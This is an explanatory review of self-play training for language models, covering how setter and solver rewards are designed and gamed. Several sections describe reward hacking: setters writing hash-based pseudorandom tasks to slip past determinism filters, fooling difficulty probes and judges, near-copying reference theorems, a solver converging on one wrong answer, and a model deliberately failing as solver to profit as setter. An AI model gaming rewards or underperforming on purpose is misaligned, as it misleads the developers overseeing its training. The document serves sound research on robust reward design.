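In self-play for language models, a setter writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and usually a program checks the answers. The setter gets more reward when the solver struggles, so the solver acts as the reference predictor. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) traces the method to robotics, where one program proposed goals for another. Because the solver keeps learning, the setter can't keep getting reward from the same task forever.

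A setter rewarded only for the solver's failures could write impossible tasks. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, avoid this with a reward that depends on s, the share of eight attempts that succeed. One language model inserts bugs into real software and also tries to repair them. As setter, it receives −1 for a bug that fails basic checks, −0.8 for one that it always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8s for any other. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward for a valid bug is

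1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26. For harder bugs, the growing risk that all eight attempts fail outweighs the extra reward for difficulty.

The training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also did better than training on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

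Other systems exclude impossible tasks in different ways. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) discards questions that the solver answers correctly too rarely. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the setter writes questions for a solver that searches for information. The solver must also answer each question when given the retrieved documents, which shows that the question has a findable answer.

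### Tasks that are hard for the wrong reason

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently intelligent setter could earn the maximum reward without teaching the solver anything. If the setter controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the ideal probability. If tests must give the same result every time, it can write one that hashes the solver's code and passes the code only if the hash is below some number. Different solutions then pass or fail as if by chance. If the setter can't change the tests, it can hide the random failure in the software and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

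A setter could also find one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust forever. For example, if the solver struggles with long multiplication, the setter can add digits whenever the solver improves. Each task is fair, but the solver practises almost nothing but long multiplication.

Wei and colleagues present these as theoretical strategies. They recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real code, keeping the setter close to its original instructions, and stopping self-play before the setter finds its best strategy. They did observe a milder problem, in which a simple prompt led the setter to produce superficial one-line bugs. Telling the setter to remove substantial pieces of code or undo historical changes produced better training material.

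In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) observed tasks whose difficulty came from randomness. Their setter wrote Python programs, and the solver had to predict what they would print. Normally a filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if both outputs matched. Without the filter, the setter produced programs whose output depended on Python's randomised hashes, on how the computer displayed decimals, or on side effects. The table shows the solver's accuracy, which was about 14% before training.

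| Answer used to measure difficulty | Reward for the solver | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | Correct answers | 71% | 0.2% |
| True output | Agreement among its own answers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Setter's claimed output | Agreement among its own answers | 67% | 0.7% |

Every version learned with the filter and collapsed without it. Pu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a small language in which every program has one definite output. There, solvers rewarded for correct answers did not collapse even without the filter, which suggests that ambiguous programs had caused the earlier failure.

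The filter worked against this setter, but a more capable one could get around it. A test that passes 26% of the time gives the same result twice in about 62% of cases. Ten runs would all agree only about 5% of the time, but a deterministic hash would give the same result however many times it was run. The setter could write a program that prints the last two bits of a hash of its input. A solver that can't compute the hash would guess correctly a quarter of the time, almost exactly the ideal rate under Wei and colleagues' formula. A designer could ban known hash functions, but by the definition of pseudorandomness, no efficient test can recognise every such puzzle from its outputs.

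Setters can also mislead a judge that estimates difficulty. In *J-Zero* (2026), a third model grades the answers, and the setter gets a higher reward when the grades are low. This could encourage malformed or nearly identical tasks, so the reward includes terms that discourage both. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) replaces the solver's attempts with a probe, a small predictor that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether a task is at the right level. A setter can learn to write tasks that the probe wrongly rates highly. When the solver fails a task that the probe rated highly, the researchers use it as a counterexample to train the next probe.

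### Rewarding what the solver learns

Even if no agent games it, a difficulty reward may not measure what a designer wants. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares Absolute Zero's difficulty reward with a reward for useful tasks. The solver trains on coding tasks, but the new reward also uses 32 mathematics problems that the setter never sees. This reward is high when training on a task would push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on those problems.

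| Setter's reward | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's reward) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Usefulness for the 32 problems | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Rewarding difficulty slightly improved coding but not mathematics. The new reward's mathematics result varied by about three points between runs, so its advantage there is uncertain.

The new reward led to a different kind of gaming when the setter could see the reference. In a second experiment, the setter saw a reference theorem, which the solver had already proved, and had to propose a related one. The reward compared the proof of the new theorem with the proof of the original. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the original theorem, many with only the names changed. Under the difficulty reward, copying had fallen below 1% by round 40.

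The researchers suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by one minus the share of words the two statements have in common. A cleverer setter might still restate the same theorem in different words. Hiding the reference, as in the coding experiment, removes the easiest way to copy it. Mittal and Gupta keep their audit sealed for the same reason.

A more direct method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and rewards the setter if the copy does better on reference problems. This measures learning itself, but it takes a lot of computation. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 hours of GPU time, while 200 steps of the gradient method took about 95.

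### When the setter and solver are the same model

Many of these systems use one model as both setter and solver. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a prompt turns the solver into a setter that tries to minimise the solver's reward. A model that understood this arrangement might fail on purpose as solver to earn more as setter.

Whether deliberate failure benefits the model depends on the size of the two rewards. In Wei and colleagues' system, the solver earns 1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failure, so deliberately failing one attempt lowers its reward by 2. The failure also lowers s by one-eighth, which raises the setter's reward by at most 0.225. The sum of the two rewards therefore falls. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the training method compares attempts with one another instead of adding rewards. Researchers have observed the copying and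 the ambiguous programs, but the risk of deliberate failure here rests on argument.

A designer can reduce the risk by using separate models, as *CompassPlay* does for theorem proving, and by rewarding the solver only for its own correct answers. Separate models could still cooperate if they shared a reward. If that reward were based on the solver's improvement, the designer would have to measure the improvement from a fixed starting point, as with the sealed audit.

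A solver can also fail without trying to help the setter. When Pu and colleagues rewarded a solver for agreement among its 16 answers and removed the filter, it learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned it a nearly perfect reward with nearly zero accuracy. Measuring the setter's tasks against the true output sped this up, because the setter wrote cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers could agree more easily. Restoring the filter kept agreement close to accuracy, even when neither model's reward used the true output. But when the filter let through just 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44.
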